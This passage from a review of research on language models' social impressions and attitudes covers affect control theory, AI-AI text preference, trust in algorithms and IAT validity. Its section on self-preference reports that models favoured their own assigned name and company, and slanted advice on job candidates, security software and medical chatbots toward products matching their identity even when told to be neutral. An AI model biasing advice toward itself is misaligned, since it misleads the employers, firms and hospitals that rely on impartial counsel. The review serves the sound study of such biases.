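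The nurse's next act starts from the impression of −0.65 instead of the stable 1.65. Assuming for simplicity that the patient's ratings stay the same, shouting again would lower the nurse's rating to −1.32. Helping would instead raise it to 0.87, and helping a second time would raise it to 1.94, slightly above the stable rating. The theory therefore predicts that the nurse will do something clearly kind, and probably more than once. A full calculation would also involve finding an act that restores the patient's lost power.

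People can also reduce deflection by reinterpreting what happened. An observer might decide that the nurse was making an aggressive patient cooperate. Another equation predicts how a modifier such as "aggressive" changes the evaluation of an identity:

*C*ₑ = −0.17 + 0.62*M*ₑ − 0.14*M*ₚ − 0.18*M*ₐ + 0.5*I*ₑ

where *M* is the modifier and *I* the identity. With invented ratings of [−1.5, 1, 1.5] for the modifier, the patient's evaluation falls from 0.9 to −1.06. If the patient's potency stays the same, the nurse who shouts at this patient ends up at −0.26 instead of −0.65. Mostafavi and Porter note that people who redefine an event seem to redefine the behaviour more often than the people involved. They might describe the shouting as a warning, for example.

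Researchers can follow a whole conversation by applying the equations repeatedly. Mostafavi and Porter simulated a customer complaining to a chatbot about a late order, with each message labelled as a behaviour such as "criticize" or "thank". Deflection rose when the customer grumbled, criticised or argued, and fell when the chatbot offered something to please the customer. Because the customers were simulated too, this illustrates the theory more than it tests it. As evidence from real people, *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* cites observational studies that found the predicted dynamics and experiments that confirmed predictions about emotions.

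### Judging events by the actor

In *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions* (2025), Ala Tak, Anahita Bolourani, Daniel Shank and Jonathan Gratch constructed nearly 26,000 social events that varied systematically in valence, arousal and dominance. They compared language models' impressions of these events with the impressions that the theory's equations predict.

The study covered base and tuned versions of Llama 3, with GPT-4 as a baseline. The tuned versions included Meta's Llama-Instruct, Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a Llama model trained on text from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. So apart from GPT-4, the study mostly concerns one family of models. All the models tested are much weaker than the best current models, which may judge events differently.

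The models' impressions depended overwhelmingly on who the actor was, regardless of what the actor did or to whom. Tak (2025), in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, calls this a kind of rigidity, in which certain actors have a default social meaning in every situation. A judge who considered only the actor would put 1.65 in all four cells of the table for the nurse, the patient and the scrooge. The equation weights the actor's goodness (0.41) and the act's goodness (0.42) almost equally, so the models differ greatly from the theory.

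Post-training did not reliably bring the models closer to the theory, even though it includes learning from people's preferences between answers. Tak reports that impressions became more extreme in some models and moved further from the theory's predictions in others. The impressions shifted in nearly every case, and the shifts were hard to predict and seldom reflected the context of the event.

Tak and colleagues were particularly interested in how tuning affects impressions of men and women. When a model relies on the actor, any initial difference between its ratings of men and women carries into every event. If it rates "woman" as weaker than "man" and gives little weight to the act, it will also rate a woman who commands or rescues someone as weaker than a man who does the same. The theory's equations also carry over part of the initial difference, but in them the act can change the impression.

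### How accurate the equations are for people

Tak and colleagues compared the models with equations, not with new human ratings of the same 26,000 events. A model's output might differ from the equations' predictions and still match people's impressions, so the conclusion depends on how well the equations predict those impressions.

Shank, who also worked on the study of language models, tested this with Hammond and Sajjad while investigating how people judge machines. They asked 405 American adults to rate actors in short sentences on scales from −4 to 4, where one point is the difference between "slightly good" and "quite good", for example. Each sentence combined one of 55 human identities with one of four behaviours (helps, pleases, fails and disappoints) towards "a person". This gave 220 average impressions to compare with the theory's predictions.

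| | Predictions within 1 point of people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | 86.4% |
| Potency | 60.9% |
| Activity | 87.3% |

Shank and colleagues acknowledge that the one-point limit is arbitrary. Accuracy falls to about 45 percent with a limit of half a point and exceeds 95 percent with a limit of two points.

For potency, a model's disagreement with the equations is weak evidence against it, because people's average impressions differ from the equations' predictions by more than a point in 39 percent of cases.

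The evidence for evaluation is much better, and it also shows that people really do take the act into account. For a nurse, the equation predicts an evaluation of 2.27 after helping a person and −0.76 after failing one. These predictions are about three points apart, so no single rating of the nurse could be within one point of both. The same holds for any neutral or good actor when one compares either good behaviour with either bad one. Someone who ignored the behaviour could therefore match the theory on at most half of the sentences about such actors, while people's average ratings matched it on 86.4 percent of all the sentences. (Shank and colleagues may have used a slightly different version of the equation, but the gap would have to shrink by about a third to undermine this argument.)

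The evidence that models neglect the recipient more than people do is weaker than the evidence that they neglect the act more. Every sentence in the study had the same recipient, so the results don't show whether people respond to a change of recipient as the equations predict. The prediction has some basis, because the recipient terms come from earlier ratings by people.

Constructing events systematically also produces some that rarely happen. The equations give a prediction for every combination of ratings, but a person might find the sentence describing such an event strange or assume an unusual background story. Shank and colleagues avoided some of these events by choosing only behaviours that fitted all their actors, which is why they had so few behaviours.

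Even for ordinary events, the best answer may differ from the theory's. The equations use only the EPA ratings of an act, so they treat any two acts with the same ratings alike. A surgeon who cuts a patient is usually doing something good, even though "cut" may be an unpleasant word. A model with knowledge of surgery should give a different answer from the equations here, and people probably would too. But this can't explain why acts in general had so little effect on the models' judgments, because knowledge of surgery should make the act matter more.

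Some of the result could also come from the wording of the question. If a prompt describes an event and then asks for a rating of "the nurse", a model might give its usual rating of nurses instead of its impression of this one. Shank and colleagues asked about "this" actor immediately after the sentence, which makes it clearer which person to rate. Researchers could give models the same 220 sentences and scales and compare the answers with the human ratings. To check the rest of the claim, they would also need new human ratings for sentences with different recipients.

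Changing only the behaviour, while keeping the actor and recipient the same, shows whether a model ignores the act. This test needs no benchmark, and errors in the equations don't affect it. If the model rates a nurse who helps someone about the same as a nurse who shouts at them, it has ignored the difference. Human ratings are still needed to decide how large the change in rating should be.

### What ratings of single words leave out

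A model can rate "nurse", "patient", "help" and "shout at" exactly as people do and still judge the four events involving the nurse differently from people. Training a model on whole events doesn't guarantee that it learns to combine ratings either. Mostafavi and colleagues trained a BERT model on sentences about social events, but its task was to predict the stable ratings of the words, not the impressions that the events create. Its high correlations with the dictionary therefore don't measure how well it predicts impressions.

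A correlation between a model's impressions and the theory's could also be misleading. Suppose that the goodness of actors and the goodness of acts are unrelated across a set of events and vary equally. Ignoring the smaller terms in the equation, a judge who looks only at the actor would have evaluations that correlate with the theory's at

0.41 / √(0.41² + 0.42²) = 0.70

This result looks respectable for a judge who doesn't know what anyone did. Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting the same kind of equation to a model's impressions and comparing the weights. A model that relies only on the actor would have a large weight for *A*ₑ and weights near zero for *B*ₑ and the products.

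Relying on the actor's identity is most harmful to people from groups that a model rates badly. If someone whose identity has an evaluation of −1 helps a patient, the equation gives them a score of 0.63, while a nurse who shouts at a patient gets −0.65. A judge who looks only at the actor would leave the helper at −1 and the nurse at 1.65, ranking the helpful person far below the abusive nurse. Tak mentions hiring, education and healthcare as areas where such judgments could matter.

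Attitudes toward single words may therefore matter more for these models than for people. When people see what someone does, the act can outweigh their attitude toward the person's group. If the act has little effect on a model's impression of the individual, its rating of the group predicts that impression better. The models may respond differently to a full account of someone's work than to one short sentence about an event.

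## Attitudes toward AI and toward the model itself

Machines can also be actors, and a language model that rates actors mainly by who they are may rate machines the same way. Studies of models' attitudes toward AI often mix four objects: AI as a field of study and business, AI systems that make predictions or give advice, text that AI has written, and the model's own name. A model could recommend a degree in AI, rate doctors as more trustworthy than algorithms, and show no preference for its own name, so each object needs its own measurement.

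### How people rate machines

Before testing whether affect control theory works for machines, Shank and colleagues had 151 American adults rate well-known technologies on evaluation, potency and activity, from −4 to 4. They also looked up which human identity in an existing dictionary had the most similar profile. Here are some of the results:

| Technology | Evaluation | Potency | Activity | Closest human identity |
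|---|---|---|---|---|
| virtual assistant | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.99 | education administrator |
| algorithm | 1.20 | 1.98 | 1.04 | administrator |
| robot | 0.69 | 1.91 | 1.32 | mayor |
| chatbot | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.74 | unwed parent |
| humanlike robot | −0.18 | 1.50 | 1.63 | divorce lawyer |
| spam bot | −2.54 | 0.42 | 1.66 | womanizer |

People rated most of the technologies as good, strong and active. They rated chatbots as neither good nor bad and neither strong nor weak. They rated robots as slightly better than chatbots and much stronger, and this difference in potency accounts for 85 percent of the squared distance between the two.

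These ratings are a rough baseline for current AI. The list does not include "artificial intelligence" or ChatGPT. More than a quarter of the people who saw "chatbot" skipped it. Those who rated it gave it almost the same evaluation and potency as "customer service bot" (0.03 and −0.26), which is probably what many of them had in mind. The raters were also young, averaging 25, and about four fifths were women.

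Shank and colleagues also tested the impression equations with machines in place of human actors. The theory's predictions for evaluation were within one point of people's ratings in 66 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for human actors. People therefore seem to judge machines by roughly the same rules they use for each other, but less consistently.

### Preference for the model's own name

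In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) report 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most of them use Bai and colleagues' word-assignment task, which was also used in the study of Straattaal. The model assigns each of eight good and eight bad words to one of two names, here the names of AI models such as GPT and Gemini. The score is the share of words that the model assigns in its own favour, meaning good words to its own name and bad words to the rival's. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

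Lehr and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 through the models' public websites. Each model favoured its own name over both rivals, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98. When they repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, the preference disappeared. The scores were 0.53 against Gemini and 0.51 against Claude, neither significantly different from 0.5.

The likely reason is that the website adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, and GPT's is widely believed to begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. Without such a prompt, GPT-4o did not reliably know what it was. When the researchers asked it which version of Claude it was, it readily answered Claude 2.0. (This was a leading question, but a model with a firm identity should have corrected it.)

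This let the researchers choose the model's identity with one line in the system prompt, which identified the model either correctly or as its rival. In another version, the rival was Kingo, a fictional model from a fictional company called Ramp AI. The table shows how much each model favoured its real name.

| Model and comparison | No identity | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
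| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Kingo | – | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | – | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | – | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Kingo | – | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Models preferred the name they were assigned in every comparison but one. In the exception, Gemini's preference for its real name fell to about zero but did not reverse. The results for Kingo are the most informative because no model can have learned anything good about Kingo from its training text. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models also favoured their own names when correctly identified, with scores from 0.64 to 0.99, and a false identity greatly reduced or reversed this preference.

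The preference also extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o strongly favoured OpenAI over Google when it was assigned the identity of ChatGPT (0.98), but favoured Google as Gemini (0.10). Its associations with the companies' chief executives changed less. Even as ChatGPT, it linked good words more with Google's Sundar Pichai than with OpenAI's Sam Altman (0.38), and this preference was much stronger as Gemini (0.09). The assigned identity evidently affected how the model viewed the executives without fully overriding their existing reputations.

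### Reading the effect sizes

Lehr and colleagues also report Cohen's *d*, which here is

*d* = (average score − 0.5) / standard deviation of the scores

By convention, a *d* of 0.8 counts as a large effect. The values on the public websites ran from 1.1 to 5.2, and some later ones look absurd. When GPT-4o compared GPT with Gemini, *d* was 2.1 under its true identity and −37.5 under the false one. The average scores, 0.943 and 0.002, are almost equally far from 0.5, so the difference in *d* comes from the standard deviations, which must have been about 0.21 and 0.013. A huge *d* in this research means the model gave nearly the same answer every time, and the average score is a better guide to how one-sided the answer was.

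Even the average score can exaggerate the strength of an association. As in the Straattaal study, a respondent can notice the two categories and apply a rule, so that all sixteen answers follow from a single decision. The most common response from correctly identified models was in fact a perfect split. In one such response, GPT-4o explained that it had considered each word's tone and the general image of each brand. On the websites, some models assigned their own name to every word, typically explaining that it would be inappropriate to give negative words to a competitor. (Lehr and colleagues excluded these responses, but including them did not change the overall pattern.)

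### Self-preference or role-play

One simple explanation is that the model rates a name more favorably when the prompt mentions it. Lehr and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o either that it was not ChatGPT or that it was not Gemini. With two of three wordings, GPT scored much lower after the first denial than after the second (0.42 against 0.77, and 0.44 against 0.82). With the third wording, it scored slightly higher after the first (0.50 against 0.38). Mentioning a name may therefore have some effect, but it can't produce results as large as those in the table.

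Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model that receives the line "You are Kingo" may just be acting as a loyal product called Kingo would. Lehr and colleagues reply that a model playing a role should also adopt a neutral role if the prompt asks for one. When they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, Gemini's score hardly changed (0.989 to 0.987). GPT-4o's score fell from 0.943 to 0.835, and the model refused to do the task 65 times, which it had not done before.

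Lehr and colleagues also replaced the names with words such as "me" and "them" and gave the models no identity. Both models still linked "me" with the good words. The researchers conclude that models have a basic association between the self and goodness, which extends to whatever identity they are given.

The neutrality test is good evidence that the preference is hard to remove, but weaker evidence against role-play. The instructions are to choose a name for every word and not to answer at random, which makes a neutral answer awkward to give. In the version with pronouns, one of the labels for others was "not me", and the model may pair bad words with any phrase containing "not", whatever it refers to. Models are also trained on a great deal of text in which people speak well of themselves, so they could have learned that speakers in general favour their own side.

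One could test this by describing Kingo's identity in the third person. The prompt would explain that an assistant named Kingo is about to do the task and ask the model to predict Kingo's answers. If the predictions favour Kingo as strongly as the model's own answers did, the experiments have found knowledge of how speakers behave and nothing special about the model's own identity. Berg and Kaiser's zones experiment suggests this could happen, since steering changed a model's own choice and its predictions of another person's choice to a similar degree.

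Newer models may also be harder to persuade that they are a different model. Lehr and colleagues used the API to ask four models that reason before answering, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about their identity. In 314 of 320 trials, the models named the right model family, even when the question assumed a wrong one. The researchers used older models for the main experiments partly for this reason, so the complete reversals may not occur in models that identify themselves correctly.

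### Job candidates and AI products

Pairing names with words has no consequences, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three business decisions. In the first, an employer was considering a candidate who praised one model and called another mediocre. In the second, a software firm was considering a security product, and in the third, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot. Both products ran on one model instead of its competitor. The models answered several questions about each decision on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the answers.

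The table shows results for comparisons between GPT and Gemini. Each number is the rating of the option linked to the model's real name minus the rating of the option linked to the rival. A positive number means the option linked to the model's real name got the higher rating.

| | GPT-4o as ChatGPT | GPT-4o as Gemini | Gemini as Gemini | Gemini as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | +0.18 | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.18 |
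| Security software | +0.12 | −0.28 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Safety of medical chatbot | +0.15 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.33 |

The models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of the 24 tests, which included similar comparisons with Claude. Instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased again made little difference.

These effects are much smaller than those in the word task, usually under a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues point out that models use only a small part of such scales, so small differences are fairly consistent. They estimate that the matching option received the higher rating about 66 percent of the time. A bias of this size could decide between two similar candidates, but it would rarely be enough to get a bad candidate chosen.

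The job candidate result could also reflect the candidate's fit with the employer rather than self-preference. An employer who asks ChatGPT for advice evidently uses ChatGPT, so a candidate who thinks it is worthless may fit in less well. The line about the model's identity therefore also provides information about the employer. A fairer test would state which AI products the firm uses and keep this the same while changing the model's identity.

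### Preference for AI-written text

Earlier research had found that models rate their own writing highly, but this may be because a model likes the style it writes in, not because it prefers itself. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly whether models prefer things described by a language model to things described by a person. The models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Because the item was the same, only the writing could make a difference.

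In the experiment, five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. Each model also chose between the human descriptions and those written by each of the five models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time. Human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36 percent of the time.

The comparison with people matters because models might choose AI-written descriptions for their quality. For products, people more often chose the human-written descriptions, which makes quality an unlikely explanation. The evidence against that explanation is weaker for scientific papers. In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), people chose GPT-4's abstracts 60 percent of the time, while most models chose them between 70 and 82 percent of the time. Laurito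 and colleagues called that result inconclusive. The human judges in the earlier version were a small group of research assistants, who are not typical shoppers.

Many models also tend to choose whichever text comes first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so this habit can't create a preference for AI-written text, but it can hide one. Suppose a model chooses the first text automatically 80 percent of the time and the AI-written text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. The automatic choices split evenly between the two kinds of text, and the total is

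0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A preference of 90 percent then looks like one of 58 percent.

The published data also show whether models favour their own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, compared how often models chose their own descriptions with how often they chose other models' descriptions, always against the human version:

| | Own descriptions | Other models' descriptions | Difference |
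|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Since every model wrote and chose equally often, these differences can't arise because one model writes unusually well or because another is especially fond of AI-written text. The average difference is 1.9 points. To see whether chance could produce it, Żatuchin reassigned the five choosing models to the five writers in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the difference each time. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a difference at least as large, so the result is not significant. The data would very probably have revealed an average preference of five points, but they can't rule out one of two or three. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as an interest. The calculation uses public data, so others can repeat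 it.)

These models shared a preference for AI-written text, and any preference for their own text was at most a tenth as large. As a possible explanation, Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models acting as judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. One model's text is probably also predictable to other models trained on similar data.

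This does not contradict the results on names, because the descriptions did not include names. Żatuchin also cites an experiment by Chae and colleagues in which merely labelling an answer as the model's own changed the answer's score. A model may therefore favour text labelled as its own and still fail to recognise its own text without a label. The five models in Laurito and colleagues' data all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be better at recognising their own text.

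### Trust in algorithms and human experts

People often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms are more accurate than human experts, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models do the same. In mid-2024, they asked eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, ranging from flying a plane to recommending music. All eight models gave the experts higher average ratings, by 5 to 31 points.

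For six of the tasks, the models then saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and had to bet 100 dollars on one of the two. One had been right nine times and the other five. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an unbiased model would bet on each equally often. But the models favoured the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, for example, they bet on it 70 percent of the time. When both predictors were algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the words "algorithm" and "expert" must have caused the bias.

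Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. They fitted a regression to the bets in each year, and converting its coefficients into probabilities gives the chance of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| | Models from 2024 | Models used in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, expert better | 31% | 93% |
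| Smaller models, algorithm better | 78% | 98% |
| Larger models, expert better | 68% | 96% |
| Larger models, algorithm better | 97% | 100% |

The older models, especially the smaller ones, often bet on an algorithm that had done no better than chance. The newer models nearly always chose the better predictor. They may still lean slightly toward algorithms, but the effect was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

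Stated trust also changed, with the average gap between experts and algorithms now close to zero. However, all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. This can happen if the algorithm is rated slightly higher on many tasks and much lower on a few. The earlier contradiction between ratings and bets has therefore slightly reversed, with newer models favouring algorithms a little more in their ratings than in their bets.

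The two experiments measure slightly different attitudes. The bet depends almost entirely on accuracy, which the trust question gives no information about. A person could reasonably prefer a human journalist to an unknown algorithm and still bet on an algorithm with a good record. But this difference doesn't justify the older models' bets on algorithms with poor records.

A model's attitude toward algorithms can also differ from its attitude toward AI. The 2024 models stated less trust when Bo and colleagues replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent", an AI system built on a language model, and more trust when the replacement was "an expert algorithm". A researcher who wants to know how a model will treat another chatbot should therefore ask about chatbots.

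### AI as a field

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) examined how models treat AI as a subject to study, a career and an investment. The latest version of the paper tests eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with little or no reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked 100 questions, such as what the top five investment sectors are right now. AI appeared in about 75 percent of the lists and was nearly always first when it did.

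There is no correct list to compare these answers with, and AI may well deserve its place. The wording probably matters too, because all the questions asked for the top, best or most promising current options. Trabelsi and colleagues cite other research which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. They therefore treat the result as a measure of how prominent AI is in models' answers, without claiming the advice is wrong.

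Salary estimates can be checked against real pay. Trabelsi and colleagues took jobs from American government records, matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, industry and area, and compared the errors in the models' estimates. Comparing errors allows for the fact that AI jobs often pay more. For example, if a model estimates $172,500 for an AI job that pays $150,000, the estimate is 15 percent too high. If the same model estimates $129,600 for a matched job that pays $120,000, the estimate is 8 percent too high. The bias toward AI is the difference, 7 percentage points. Across the eleven models, the actual difference was 7.5 points.

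In a second test, Trabelsi and colleagues changed only a job's title and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2 percent. AI jobs pay somewhat more than matched jobs, which justifies part of this increase. They put the unjustified part at 7.3 percent, which implies a real premium of about 2.7 percent (1.102 / 1.073 = 1.027). They swapped whole titles because too few jobs differed only in the word "AI", so some of the effect may come from other words in the titles.

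The models also overestimated how many students complete AI degrees, by 28 percent more than for similar computing degrees. This figure is less certain (95 percent confidence interval: 13 to 46 percent). It fell to 15 percent among programmes with a record from the previous year. New programmes take time to produce graduates, which may explain part of the 28 percent.

Overestimating something is different from liking it. A person who despises investment bankers may still overestimate their pay, perhaps because the news mostly reports the largest bonuses. A model could likewise overestimate the pay of AI jobs after training on many articles about exceptional salaries. On the semantic differential, a high salary estimate might reflect potency at least as much as evaluation. Measuring liking would require a question that approval and importance lead a model to answer differently, such as whether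 a town should welcome a new AI company.

The January 2026 version of the study includes a test of internal representations that the latest version leaves out. In twelve models with public weights, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the hidden states for "Artificial Intelligence" and thirteen other fields with those for positive phrases such as "The leading academic discipline", neutral phrases, and negative phrases such as "The most disappointing academic discipline". On average, AI was the closest field to all three kinds of phrase.

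If the models associated AI mainly with good things, AI should have been closer to the positive phrases and farther from the negative ones. Trabelsi and colleagues had expected this pattern, but concluded that AI is central among academic fields in these models whether or not the context is favourable. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because some vectors are close to many others for reasons unrelated to meaning. The field that came closest to AI was earth science, which is not one of the most discussed disciplines. The similarity may depend partly on how a field's name is worded.

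The cause of the pro-AI answers is unknown. Besides enthusiastic training text, Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models may favour AI because their instructions identify them as AI assistants. The instructions in their recommendation experiment did not do this, but newer models can often identify themselves as AI without being told. A researcher could use Lehr and colleagues' method to test the second explanation, by telling a model that it is a human careers adviser and checking whether it ranks AI lower.

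### What a full profile of AI would add

None of these experiments measures potency or activity. They record whether a model links a name with good words, trusts an algorithm, chooses a text or predicts a high salary. Describing these results only as for or against AI would leave out whether the model rates AI as strong or weak. A model could rate AI as good and strong, like a trusted expert, or as good and weak, like a well-meaning child. It could also rate AI as bad and strong, which would fit a model that reports little trust in an algorithm but still bets on it.

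Affect control theory gives an idea of how much this could matter. In its equation for how good an actor seems, the potency of the recipient counts as well as the recipient's evaluation. Suppose that two AI systems both have an evaluation of 1, but one has a potency of −1 and the other a potency of 2. The equation gives these evaluations of a nurse who helps or shouts at each:

| | Good and weak AI | Good and strong AI |
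|---|---|---|
| Nurse helps | 2.59 | 2.06 |
| Nurse shouts at | −0.73 | −0.13 |

Shouting at the weak AI makes the nurse look much worse, and helping it makes the nurse look better. The equation is based on people's judgments of other people, so its numbers are only illustrative for machines, and a language model might not follow it.

A researcher could obtain such profiles by asking models to rate "AI", "chatbot", "robot" and "algorithm" on all the scales of the semantic differential. Shank and colleagues have human ratings for all of these words except "AI", which people would need to rate. As with other prompted ratings, it would help to ask the models separately how the average American would rate each word.

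The model's own name could be tested in the same way, with and without an assigned identity. Kingo would be especially useful because it has no reputation. If a model assigned Kingo's identity rates Kingo as better but no stronger, the identity affects only evaluation. If potency also rises, the model may overestimate what Kingo can do. That overestimate would be a more serious problem when someone asks whether an AI system is ready to treat patients.

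## How well measured attitudes predict what models do

Most people who measure a model's attitudes want to know how the model will treat a job applicant, a patient or a customer. The score helps them only if it predicts that behavior. Psychologists have argued for many years about the predictive validity of the IAT, and their estimates suggest how large a correlation with behavior to expect from this kind of measure.

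### What the IAT predicts in people

In their meta-analysis *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues pooled the results of 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgments or physiological reactions. People's own reports of their attitudes had a higher correlation, at 0.36. On race, where people have more reason to hide their views, the IAT had the higher correlation (0.24 against 0.12). Four years later, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues estimated the IAT's correlation for race at only 0.15.

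To make these numbers easier to judge, the last column shows how often, out of two people, the one with the higher IAT score also discriminates more. This assumes that IAT scores and discrimination both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 55% |
| 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.37 | 14% | 62% |

In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) traced most of the disagreement to the choice of studies. The 2009 team counted a correlation only if there was a reason to expect one. Oswald's team counted any behaviour that arguably measured discrimination, including 33 correlations with how people treated or judged White people, which averaged −0.02. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rules to the Oswald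 team's data, the correlation for race rose to 0.20.

They also argued that small effects matter when they affect many people or the same person many times. If a bias lowers each person's chance of a favourable decision from 50 to 48 percent, nobody would notice it in a single case, but a million people would receive about 20,000 fewer favourable decisions. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that such calculations depend on untested assumptions about life outside the laboratory, and that every meta-analysis shows that the IAT predicts poorly. The argument for small effects seems stronger for chatbots than for people, since a single model may advise millions of users.

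The largest meta-analysis of this question covers 217 reports and 36,071 people. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) estimated how much implicit and explicit measures each add to the other in predicting behaviour, and got coefficients of 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. The results varied so much that they would expect correlations anywhere between −0.14 and 0.32. The correlation averaged 0.37 in studies that set out to test the link, used a standard IAT with clearly opposite attributes, compared behaviour toward two groups, and chose behaviour that closely matched the test, but only 13 results came from such studies. It averaged 0.02 in studies that did poorly on these criteria, which produced only 6 results. The median sample was 40 people, which is too small to detect a correlation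 below 0.43 reliably.

Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, used data from more than 120,000 volunteers on 250 outcomes, such as support for a policy or past contact with a group. The IAT's average correlation with these outcomes was 0.079. For a version that tests associations with only the stigmatised group, it was 0.098. Participants reported all the outcomes themselves, so these figures don't show how well either test predicts observed behaviour.

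By this standard, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between a model's attitude score and its behaviour would be respectable. The human studies also suggest that such a correlation is more likely when the behaviour closely matches the attitude and involves a direct comparison of two groups.

### Word embeddings and the programs built on them

The first tests in machines of whether measured attitudes predict behavior used word embeddings, which engineers built into larger programs. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) built two kinds of program on embeddings. One works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may decide that "she" is the nurse rather than the farmer. The other detects hate speech on Twitter.

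They measured bias in each embedding with the WEAT and bias in each program by comparing its errors for different groups. They then strengthened or weakened the bias in the embeddings, by removing sentences from the training text or moving the vectors, and measured both again. If the WEAT were a good predictor, more biased embeddings should have produced more biased programs. This happened for pronouns, but only with Word2Vec. With fastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words, there was no significant correlation. For hate speech, they found no consistent relationship in English or Spanish. They advised researchers to test the finished program rather than rely on the WEAT.

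Katô and Miyao (2024) noticed in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two measurements often concerned different stereotypes. The WEAT word lists covered careers, families, mathematics, science and the arts, while the pronoun test covered jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the test material and added a comparison by race. The table shows the range of correlations between the WEAT and the bias of the programs.

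| Program | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the lists turned no correlation into a very high one for pronouns, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the program has to use more than the associations of single words. The pronoun program links a job to "he" or "she", which is very similar to what the WEAT does.

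The high correlations also come from embeddings that the researchers had pushed far in both directions. Ordinary embeddings presumably differ less and would be harder to rank with the WEAT. Even with a neutral WEAT score of 0, the pronoun program did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Later research on language models has also produced mixed results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work in which some researchers found only weak links between internal bias and behaviour in models fine-tuned for a task, while others found stronger links in models that received only a prompt. This difference is to be expected, because fine-tuning changes the model after its bias is measured. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the earlier failures to mismatched measures, and reports that biases do carry over to later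 tasks when the same kind of measure is used for both. However, the two results may then agree because the tests are alike.

### From word associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues devised the word-assignment task to find out whether models that pass explicit bias tests discriminate in less obvious ways. They published the results as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), after an earlier version called *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). Other researchers later used the task with Straattaal and with models' own names.

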